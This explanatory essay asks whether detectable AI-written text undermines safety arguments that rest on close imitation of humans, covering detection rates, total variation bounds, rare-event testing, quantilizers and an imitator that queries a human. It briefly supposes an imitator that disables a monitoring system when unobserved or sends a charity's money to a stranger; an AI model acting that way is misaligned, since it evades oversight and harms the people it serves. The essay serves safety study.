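# Does detectable machine text show a harmless difference of style or a difference that matters for safety?

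## What text detectors measure and what is in dispute

A text detector is a program or a person that judges whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Teachers and editors use detectors mainly to catch undeclared AI writing. Detectors are also relevant to AI safety, because some proposals for safe AI rest on the claim that a system imitates people closely and will therefore act as they do. Yet detectors can still tell machine text from human text. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *IdeaLens* that the commercial detector Pangram 4 flags 97.3% of machine-written documents on average and 0.3% of human ones. People disagree about whether this undermines the claim of close imitation or only reveals habits of wording. They also disagree about whether a system that no detector catches could still depart from human conduct in some rare, high-stakes decision.

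### Language models as imitators

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude from one in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the model until it predicts well how each document continues in an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why the model learns more than phrases this way. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it needs some version of the multiplication procedure, and to continue an argument on a web forum, it needs some representation of what the participants want and how each of them writes.

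This stage produces a base model, which is trained to imitate what a human would write in the same situation. The human it imitates depends on the document. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train on almost all sources of written text, not on one person's output, so a base model imitates a very large and mixed population.

In post-training, the second stage, developers instead give the model conversations between a user and an assistant and reinforce the answers they prefer. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An answer can receive a high reward without being one that a person would have written.

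Developers usually keep the model close to its starting point during tuning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all the leading language models of the time as systems trained on reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This penalty, called KL divergence, grows large when the tuned model gives substantial probability to an output that the base model gives almost none. Outcomes that are very unlikely under the base model should therefore stay unlikely after tuning. But the base model only approximates the people who wrote the training text, so an assistant differs from them both because pre-training was imperfect and because reward training changed the model.

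How wide the second gap has become is an empirical question. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in post-training would make models less similar to their base models. They also say that post-training grew a great deal during 2025, but that they had no sense that treating an assistant as a human-like character had become a worse guide to its behaviour.

The second stage of training has a measurable effect, at least in prose. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, gave models a dense, noun-heavy style and limited their ability to mimic other styles. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of LLaMA 3.1 matched human style best overall, and a much older base model, davinci-002, also did very well. Some of what makes a chatbot's writing recognisable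 therefore seems to come from reward and instruction training rather than a failure to learn how people write.

### Why designers want systems bounded by human behaviour

People have long experience of how other people behave and go wrong, but no comparable experience of machines that pursue a goal by whatever means score well. This makes it appealing to build machines that imitate people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda, expressed the hope that an agent that imitates aligned humans well enough should also be aligned, meaning that it acts as its users intend. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wrote that if an imitator runs in place of a human demonstrator, events should unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time.

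Cognitive emulation, which the AI safety company Conjecture announced in February 2023, is probably the best-known proposal to take human limits as a design target. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building systems that reach their results by human-like reasoning, so that one that plays chess well does so for the reasons a strong human player does. The systems would emulate the logic of human thought, not the neurons. Either a neural network or an ordinary program could carry out a given step of reasoning, provided that the step did what human thought would do and nothing unaccounted for happened behind it. Builders would keep track of every component whose workings they did not understand and use as few of them as possible. Understanding the system this way was supposed to let them predict its capabilities and keep them within a human range.

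Conjecture also gave a test for whether someone had really built such a system: replacing the humans in any scheme with emulations should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. When in doubt, the system should fail in the ways people fail. The company argued from familiarity, because laws and institutions already assume agents with roughly human abilities, and people know fairly well when human thinking works acceptably. It did not claim that people are inherently safe, and it conceded that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with an emulation.

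Training a network on human text is not enough to make it a cognitive emulation. Conjecture counted large pre-trained models further trained with reinforcement learning among the things to avoid, and it published few technical details. A detector that identifies ChatGPT's text therefore does not directly test the 2023 design, but it does test the broader idea that a machine can match human behaviour closely enough for the match to count as evidence of safety. Conjecture's later web page, *Cognitive Emulation*, describes a more modest approach in which developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly as components of automated workflows.

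The claim that a system closely imitates people is meant to support the inference that if people rarely do X in a certain situation, the system will rarely do X there either. Its rate of X should be close to the human base rate, which is how often people do X in that situation. Nobody has to inspect the system's goals or list forbidden acts, because the single premise of close imitation covers every X.

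Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not take total control over humanity and then accept human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few who did would then accept extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Other writers dispute this. Detection matters to the argument because Cohen and Hutter describe indistinguishability from humans as the target of training, and a detector measures how far a system's writing falls short of that target.

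### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Most automated detectors score each text by how much it looks like machine writing. According to its maker, Pangram learns from examples a kind of map on which authors with similar styles lie close together, and human and machine texts form separate clusters. People can also detect machine text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators to label 300 articles and explain their decisions. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong about one article. Those five relied heavily on words that chatbots favour, and also on formality, originality and clarity.

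A detector flags a text as machine-written if its score reaches a chosen threshold. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sets the threshold in the usual way, at the score that only the top 1% of texts known to be human-written reach. The detection rate is the share of machine texts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, which this method sets at 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

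The share of flags that are correct is a third number, and it is easily confused with the first two. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) applies an imaginary detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% to two piles of 10,000 essays.

| | 100 essays are machine-written | 5,000 essays are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine essays flagged | 95 of 100 | 4,750 of 5,000 |
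| Human essays wrongly flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Total flags | 590 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 16% | 95% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but most of the essays it flags in the first pile were written by people, because that pile contains so many human essays. A teacher with one flagged essay needs the figure in the last row. Whether a system imitates people closely is a question about two sources of text, not the origin of one essay, so the relevant figure is the gap between the two rates, 95% and 5%. That gap puts a lower limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any one event.

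Both rates depend on the detector and the texts it is tested on. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, so machine assistance made the essays look more human. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. This signal was real, but it had more than one cause, since machine text tends to be predictable and so does the prose of a careful writer with a small vocabulary. The detectors in the experiment are now old, and these figures should not be taken to describe current ones.

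### Wording, ideas and conduct

An imitator can differ from people in its wording (how it says something), its ideas (what it decides to say), and its conduct (what it decides or does).

If a charity's treasurer asks what to do about a supplier's invoice that has arrived twice, a colleague might answer, "Don't pay the second one till you've rung them." A chatbot might answer, "It would be advisable to withhold payment of the duplicate invoice pending confirmation from the supplier." Most readers would guess at once which answer came from the chatbot, but the treasurer would do the same thing whichever one she followed.

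"I'd ring the supplier first and pay it afterwards" and "I'd pay it first and ring the supplier afterwards" have the same length and tone and use the same words in a different order, but the second may cost the charity its money.

Ideas can vary while both wording and advice stay much the same. Two advisers might both hold the payment, one because clerks make mistakes and the other because duplicate invoices can be a sign of fraud. A public dispute in August 2026 was about this distinction between ideas and words. Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's editorial pages, defended the piece by arguing that what matters is whether it reflects the author's original argument, though he offered no evidence from the writing process.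 Rajendhran and colleagues, who retell the episode, count a document's claims, events and organisation among its ideas, separate from the words that express them.

In the invoice example, the system's conduct is advice, so it appears in the text. If the charity gives the system access to its bank account, the conduct includes the payment, and a detector that reads only the accompanying message may have no relevant text to analyze.

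### Three arguments about what detection means

The style argument holds that detectable differences lie in wording and have no bearing on safety. Post-training gives assistants a recognisable style, and detectors respond to style. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detectors it tested were sensitive to stylistic cues. On this view, the style is like a regional accent, which is easy to recognise but doesn't show whether the speaker would embezzle. A safety claim about conduct requires only that the conduct match.

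According to the refutation argument, any reliable detection disproves the claim that a system closely imitates people. Close imitation was supposed to be a guarantee about all of the system's acts, including those nobody thought to test. A successful detector identifies a kind of text that the system and people produce at clearly different rates, even though text is the medium where developers had the most human data to copy. Anyone who answers that this difference is harmless has given up the general guarantee and must show, for each kind of conduct that matters, that the system is close to people there.

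The rare-decision objection is that an imitator no detector catches may still act unlike a human in situations too rare to have been tested, such as a chance to disable a monitoring system when nobody is likely to notice. Ordinary samples of text will contain few such situations or none. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect unhuman behavior in them. In a novel setting, even an ideal statistical imitator has too little data to rule out actions that the humans it copies would never take, so it must give those actions some probability.

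Several kinds of evidence bear on these arguments. Mathematical proofs establish what a given pair of rates implies about two sources. A published debate, much of it on internet forums, examines whether an imitator that people could not tell from a human would be safe. Some researchers have run controlled experiments that change wording, ideas or conduct separately, and others have given people and models the same decisions to make. There are also real incidents in which AI systems did things their developers had not intended.

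## What a successful detection proves

The lower limit that a detector's two rates put on total variation distance (TV) follows from how that distance is defined. Call the human source H and the machine source M, and let E be any property that a text can have, such as containing the word "advisable" or recommending that the treasurer hold a payment. H(E) and M(E) are the probabilities that a text from each source has that property. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, write TV as the largest gap between them:

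TV(H, M) = max over all E of |H(E) − M(E)|

Suppose there are only three possible answers to the treasurer's question. People give them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a chatbot gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. No property has a larger gap than "is the first answer", which has a gap of 0.3, so TV is 0.3. Adding up the differences text by text and halving the total gives the same number:

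TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)| = 1 − Σ min{H(x), M(x)}

The last sum is the overlap between the two sources, which here is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Schnell uses the overlap to work out how well the best possible detector could do. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a source and shows the detector one text x from it. The detector knows both sets of probabilities, so its best rule is to name whichever source is more likely to produce x. It is wrong when x came from the other source, which happens with probability ½ min{H(x), M(x)}. Summing over all texts gives

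best error = ½ Σ min{H(x), M(x)} = (1 − TV)/2

With the three answers, even the best possible detector errs 35% of the time. Such a detector can only guess when the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and never errs when TV is 1, which happens only if no text could come from both sources.

### From two rates to a distance

A real detector doesn't know these probabilities. But "the detector flags this text" is itself a property of a text, and so it is one of the events E in the definition. Its probability is the detection rate under M and the false-positive rate under H. TV is the largest gap over all events, so it is at least as large as this one:

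TV ≥ detection rate − false-positive rate

If a detector flags 97% of machine texts and 0.01% of human texts, the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text is at least 0.9699 for the kinds of text tested. Rajendhran and colleagues report average rates of 97.3% and 0.3% for Pangram, which give a lower bound of 0.970.

Whether the false-positive rate is 0.01% or 0.3% matters a great deal to a student whose essay the detector flags, but it hardly affects the distance. This helps because such low rates are hard to measure. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, a rate of 0.02% with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%. Researchers also need texts that they know people wrote. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*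 (2026) uses web pages from 2019 to 2021, before capable language models existed, so every flag is an error. Researchers can't be as sure about recent text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a detector called Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and nobody could verify who had written them.

The lower limit on TV applies only to the kinds of text tested. Pangram missed 45.2% of the health-science abstracts that language models had rewritten and 26.5% of the social-science ones, so TV is at least about 0.55 and 0.73 for those texts. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram caught 65.6% of passages from maths-heavy scientific writing at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although Pangram's maker reports accuracy above 99% in other fields. The best simple classifier it tested caught only 30.8% of proofs by frontier models. A detector can miss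 a difference that exists, so a low detection rate gives a weak lower limit on TV and no upper limit. These results therefore don't show that machines write more like people in those fields.

Many papers summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds with a figure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the detection rate at each false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area beneath it is the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that

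AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the inequality above. At a false-positive rate of x, the detection rate is at most x + TV, and never more than 1. The ROC curve therefore can't go above a line that starts at height TV and rises until it reaches 1. The area above this line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, and no detector's curve can enter it. Subtracting the triangle's area, (1 − TV)²/2, from 1 gives the largest possible AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.9, the triangle's area can be at most 0.1, so 1 − TV is at most √0.2, or about 0.447, and TV is at least about 0.55.

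### Why detection refutes closeness of whole texts

If a developer's claim of a TV of at most 0.05 is true, no property of the system's texts, from commas to recommendations, is more than five percentage points more or less common than in human texts. A detector with a gap of 0.97 shows that at least one property differs by 97 points, so the claim is false. The refutation argument is sound to this extent, but the system's recommendations may still match people's.

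Total variation distance (TV) is arguably too strict a standard. Language models choose words with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number called a seed. Sadasivan and colleagues recount a point made by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, that a person is extraordinarily unlikely to write exactly one of the texts that the generator can lead to. TV is therefore almost 1 however well the model imitates human writing. In response, Sadasivan and colleagues defined a computational version of the distance, which counts only properties that a program can check in a feasible amount of time. Pseudorandomness adds almost nothing to this distance, because no feasible program can exploit it without knowing the seed. A working detector is a feasible program, so its success also refutes the weaker and more reasonable claim that machine and human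 text are close by this computational measure.

A more serious difficulty is the choice of human texts for the comparison. The theorem holds for any two sources, including two human ones. A program could probably separate mathematicians' proofs from schoolchildren's exam essays almost perfectly, but this would not show that mathematicians do not behave like people. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, because it varies with subject, age, education, native language and editorial convention. The refutation argument therefore works only if the human texts come from the people and situations that the system is supposed to imitate. Some tests come close to this. Schnell describes work by Yang Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for postgraduate study, and reported near-perfect separation of human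 essays from ChatGPT's. Differences of genre cannot explain much of that gap, because the exam is standardised.

### Summaries of a text

Safety arguments usually concern some part of what a system writes, such as the action it recommends. A recommendation is a summary of the text, in the sense that anyone who has the text can work out the recommendation, while the reverse is impossible. For any summary f,

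TV(f(H), f(M)) ≤ TV(H, M)

This holds because every property of the summary is also a property of the text. TV is a maximum over events, and "recommends holding the payment" is one of those events. Looking only at recommendations leaves fewer events, which can lower the maximum but never raise it. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Schnell writes that a cruder score "may lose separation but cannot create it". A detector's score is also a summary of the text, so it gives a lower limit on TV.

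The inequality allows the distance between recommendations to be zero even when the distance between texts is nearly 1. For example, a model might use a stock phrase, such as "it would be advisable to", in 98% of its answers to treasurers, while people use it in 1% of theirs. A program that searches for the phrase would have a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so the TV between the texts is at least 0.97. The table compares two such models.

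| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the stock phrase | 1% | 98% | 98% |
| Answers that recommend holding the payment | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Lower limit on the TV between texts, from the phrase | | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| TV between recommendations | | 0 | 0.70 |

Model A gives the same advice as people and Model B gives very different advice, but the phrase detector identifies their text at the same rates.

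Even Model A's match may hide differences, because opposite choices can produce equal totals. Suppose half of a charity's invoices are duplicates, and people hold 90% of the duplicates and 10% of the rest. A model that holds 10% of the duplicates and 90% of the rest also holds half of all invoices. The TV between the two sets of recommendations is then zero, but it is 0.8 when each recommendation is paired with its invoice type. A system acts as people do only if its choices match theirs in each situation.

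Watermarks are a real-world example like the stock phrase. To watermark a model's text, a developer secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, based on the preceding word, and makes the model favour green ones. A program that knows the division detects the watermark by counting the green words. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a detection rate of 99.8% at a false-positive rate of 1% for one such scheme on news articles, which implies a TV of at least 0.988. The developer created this signal by changing the model's word choice, and readers do not notice it.

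Very shallow features can also separate human text from machine text that has no watermark. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a simple statistical model on passages in Kazakh, using only 23 surface measurements, such as the spread of sentence lengths and the rates of punctuation and digits. The model reached an AUROC of 0.979, which requires a TV of at least about 0.8. None of the measurements captures what a passage recommends, so the result doesn't show whether the ideas in the passages differed. In English, the ideas do seem to differ. Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector that works from outlines of documents' content, and it flagged 91.1% of machine documents and 0.6% of human ones. Those rates require a TV of at least about 0.9 between the human and machine outlines.

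### How small differences add up

So far the detector has examined one text at a time. With more texts, even a slight difference becomes easy to see. Suppose people use a certain turn of phrase in 45% of their texts and a model uses it in 55%, that nothing else differs, and that each text is independent of the others. The TV for one text is only 0.1. A detector that counts the phrase across many texts from the same source does much better:

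| Texts examined | Error of the best detector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 100 | about 16% |
| 400 | about 2% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% |

The average counts in 100 texts are 45 and 55, and chance often moves a count by five or more. In 1,000 texts the averages are 450 and 550, and chance rarely moves a count by 50. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derived the general relation for independent samples. To reach a target AUROC of A, the number of texts needed is of the order of

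(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

Halving the distance quadruples the number of texts needed. The formula that Ghosal and colleagues give contains the same inverse square, although they describe the growth as exponential in the overlap.

Calling text "undetectable" therefore means little without stating how much text the detector can examine. A chatbot that produces millions of answers could pass as human in each one and still be easy to identify from the whole collection. But success on a large collection is weaker evidence against close imitation than success on a single text. The TV for n independent texts is at most n times the TV for one, so a gap of 0.9 on batches of 1,000 texts guarantees only that the TV per text is at least 0.0009. Detectors like Pangram reach their rates on single documents, so their results are strong evidence against close imitation.

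The arithmetic would be the same if the 45% and 55% were rates of recommending some action, so researchers who care about conduct can count decisions instead of phrases.

### The 2023 dispute over whether detection is possible

Both parts of this mathematics come from a dispute about cheating and misinformation. Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that reliable detection would get harder as language models improved. They had shown that repeated paraphrasing by another model defeated many detectors, and offered their theorem as a deeper reason for pessimism. It implies that if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is below 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.7. Detecting more than 90% of machine text with fewer than 1% false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89.

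The pessimistic conclusion also required the assumption that, among models that mimic human text, more advanced ones come closer to it. Sadasivan and colleagues called this intuitive but hard to check, because there are too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities, so they tested it in two simplified settings. In the first, they trained small neural networks to imitate an invented source of three-symbol sequences with known probabilities, and larger networks came closer. In the second, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the web text it was meant to imitate. To make the number of possible sequences small enough to count, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each word or word fragment with its group's label. The estimated distance from the web text was smaller for larger models.

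The GPT-2 experiment measures total variation (TV) distance on sequences of five labels that summarize the text. Summarizing can't increase this distance, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on the true one. That bound falls with model size, but the true distance may have fallen less or not at all.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the theorem was too pessimistic for many practical cases, because a detector can often use more than one text from the same source. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. Enough independent samples will separate human from machine text as long as their distributions are not identical. With a TV of 0.1, the highest possible AUROC is about 0.6 for one sample and approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

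Their experimental results went in the direction the theory predicted. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but performance still rose with length. Giving a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the second passage only added another score of the same quality, with normally distributed errors, the AUROC would rise to only about 81%, so something else in the set-up probably contributed.

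In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues objected that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in one document depend on each other, and a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times. Chakraborty and colleagues had a second theorem for dependent samples, which shows that detection requires more samples when the dependence is stronger. Detection remains possible in principle, but ten sentences from one essay may provide much less evidence than ten separate essays.

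*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) repeats the pessimistic argument that detection will work only until models approximate human text well enough. It relies on Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), where KL measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect predictor would. Training reduces KL, so TV should eventually shrink too. But the KL for a whole text is the sum of the shortfalls at every word. For the inequality to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 for a 500-word text, the average shortfall per word must be at most 0.00004 in natural-log units. A model could predict each next word very well and still miss that target by a wide margin.

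In 2026, Pangram still detects single documents from models much more capable than GPT-2 at rates far better than chance. This is evidence against the assumption that more capable models write more like people. It does not contradict the theorem, which makes no prediction about TV. Reward training may explain part of the remaining difference between models' text and people's.

Schnell's September 2026 paper concludes that the two sides never contradicted each other. One result describes what happens when two sources become more alike, while the other describes how far additional evidence can help tell them apart if some difference remains. Schnell adds that a detector has to distinguish between two changing groups of sources, because models and prompts change and people adapt their writing to the tools they use.

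He also shows what a tester gains by asking questions. A detector that receives a finished essay has only that text to work with, whereas the interrogator in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game could choose each question after hearing the last answer. Each questioning strategy produces its own pair of human and machine transcripts, with its own TV distance. The best strategy makes this distance largest, and being free to adapt the questions can never reduce that maximum. A tester concerned with safety therefore doesn't have to wait for a difference in conduct to turn up in ordinary essays, but can describe a decision and ask what the system would do.

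A reliable detector disproves close imitation of whole texts, so defenders of the style argument need separate evidence that the difference lies only in wording. Defenders of the refutation argument have to accept that Models A and B get the same detection score, so the score alone can't show whether a gap of 0.97 comes entirely from a favourite phrase or accompanies advice that almost no person would give.

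## What a failed detection leaves open

When no detector can tell an imitator's output from a person's, the imitator may really be close to people, or the detectors may have missed a difference. Real closeness would be very valuable. If the total variation distance (TV) between the system's behaviour and people's is at most e over the situations that actually arise, then no event, including a catastrophe, can differ in probability by more than e. For example, if e is one in a million and people commit some act in one decision out of a billion, the system commits it in at most about one out of a million. Cohen and Hutter's informal case for imitation depends on this kind of closeness.

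A failed detection shows only that the detectors used found no difference in the sampled outputs. A better detector might pick up a property that the others missed, but no detector can find behavior that doesn't appear in the sample.

### One act in a million

Imagine an imitator that copies a human exactly, except that in one decision out of a million, at random, it does something the human never would, such as sending a charity's whole balance to a stranger. Its TV from the human is one in a million. The probability that a test on 10,000 outputs contains the act is

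1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.

Even a detector designed to look for exactly this act does barely better than chance. Given a batch of 10,000 outputs from either the human or the imitator, the best possible detector misidentifies the source 49.5% of the time. Yet if copies of the system then make a billion decisions, the act happens about 1,000 times.

According to Srivastava (2026) in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε independent trials to have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing a behaviour of frequency ε. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million outputs, the tester needs about three million outputs.

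Running the same calculation backwards gives the rule of three, a 95% upper limit on the rate of an event that has not occurred in n trials. The limit is the rate p at which n trials would have a 5% chance of producing no events, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the limit is about 3/n. For 10,000 outputs without the event, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate in the example. At the limit, a billion decisions would include 300,000 such acts.

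Drug regulators use this rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, with n as the size of the subgroup. Similarly, if only 30 of 10,000 outputs in an AI test involve control of a bank account, finding no misconduct in those 30 only limits the rate of misconduct with bank accounts to about 10%.

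The rule covers one kind of act, chosen before the test, but testers usually want to rule out many. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this by putting a limit on the probability of the most likely outcome missing from the sample. By a rough calculation, the limit rises from 0.03% for a single act to 0.1% for all unseen acts at once. At most 1,000 mutually exclusive acts can each have a probability of 0.1% or more, and the chance that a given one of them never appears in 10,000 outputs is at most 0.0045%. The chance that at least one of them never appears is therefore at most 4.5%.

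Clean results are still evidence, but they are weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much more likely a clean result is if a model does harm at half of a given rate rather than at the full rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, and about 1.003 times as likely at 0.5 in 100,000 as at 1 in 100,000. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

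Kaur also shows that a tester who can provoke the act learns far more than one who waits for it. In an illustrative case, a method elicits harm in 90% of attempts if the model is unsafe and 10% if it is safe. One failed attempt with that method provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Differences and ratios

Even a known limit on TV may be too weak to guard against disasters. If people cause a disaster in one out of a billion decisions and a system causes it in one out of a million, the probabilities differ by less than one in a million, but the system causes the disaster a thousand times as often. Such events need a limit on the ratio of the probabilities, so that no event is more than k times as likely under the system as under people. The table compares a limit of 0.001 on TV with a limit of 10 on the ratio.

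| How often people do it | Highest rate if TV is at most 0.001 | Highest rate if the ratio is at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10.1% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | about 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 0.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| Never | 0.1% | Never |

The limit on total variation is stricter than the ratio limit for common acts, but nearly useless for very rare ones. Testing can't easily establish the ratio limit, though. To show that a system does something in fewer than 1 in 100 million decisions, a tester would need about 300 million trials in which it never happens. For very rare acts, the assurance has to come from how engineers build the system.

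Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) have such a limit. *New paper* (2015), the announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how they choose actions. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, which might reflect how likely a human is to take each one, and a utility function that scores their results. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10% of the distribution. Each action in that group becomes ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and the rest are never chosen.

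Suppose the utility function mistakenly gives its highest score to a catastrophe. With a 0.1-quantilizer, the catastrophe is still at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Taylor proved that the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is also at most ten times the expected harm from relying on its base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is a hundred times. The proof holds even if no one knows what the harms are.

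A 0.1-quantilizer has a total variation distance of 0.9 from its base distribution because it never takes the lower-ranked 90% of actions. Anyone who could watch its decisions would soon tell it from a human. The one-in-a-million imitator has a tiny total variation distance from the human, but it satisfies no ratio limit because the human never commits its bad act. So passing almost every detection test doesn't establish a limit on rare catastrophes, and a system can have a strict limit even if it is easy to detect.

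Quantilizers need a safe base distribution. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human behaviour might qualify because a teacher who writes a reward function may forget some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. Repeated decisions are harder to keep safe, because if each of ten steps can become ten times as likely, a harmful plan that needs all ten can become ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

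### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Quantilizers also leave open how to get an accurate distribution of human actions. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that learns this distribution while it acts. It starts with a list of candidate models of the human, each with a prior weight. It then runs once, continuously, with no resets or separate training phase. Each step goes as follows.

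1. The imitator updates the weights from the choices it has seen the human make, and keeps the leading candidates. A setting called α determines how many it keeps, with a smaller α keeping more.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. When the candidates disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the human to choose.

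For example, if the leading candidate models give probabilities of 11%, 22% and 44% that the human would take some action, the imitator takes it with the lowest of these probabilities, 11%. As long as the correct model is among the leading candidates, this probability can't be higher than the human's own, so the imitator never does anything on its own that the human would never do.

The theorem assumes that the correct model of the human is on the original list and that α is well below that model's prior weight, w. The chance that the correct model ever drops out of the leading group is at most α/w. The theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Beyond that, the environment can be anything, and the human can act randomly and change over time.

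Under these assumptions, an event that is extremely unlikely when the human makes every choice is also unlikely when the imitator runs. The result covers any event, so nobody has to list the bad ones. It also applies from the first step, before the imitator has learned anything about the human.

The actual limit is very loose. If P is the human's probability of causing the event, the limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/(log 1/P)³. With two possible actions, 1,000 steps, a w of 0.01 and an α of 0.001, P has to be smaller than about 1 in 10^734,000 for the formula to give any limit below 100%. The correct model also has a chance of up to 10% of dropping out, and the theorem sets no limit on what happens in that case. A smaller α would reduce this chance but loosen the other limit, which grows with 1/α³. The theorem therefore supports the design in principle but doesn't give a probability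 that a developer could rely on.

The imitator's questions take up the human's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step, summed over all time, have a finite expected total. Questions therefore become rarer, but they may never stop. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would fit this result and ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

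Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's own simulation needed fewer queries. In it, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models of the agent. It queried her about 487 times on average across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which would bring a request, and no client left. However, the agent in this example exactly follows one of the candidate models, and the three acknowledge that in many real settings no candidate will match the human.

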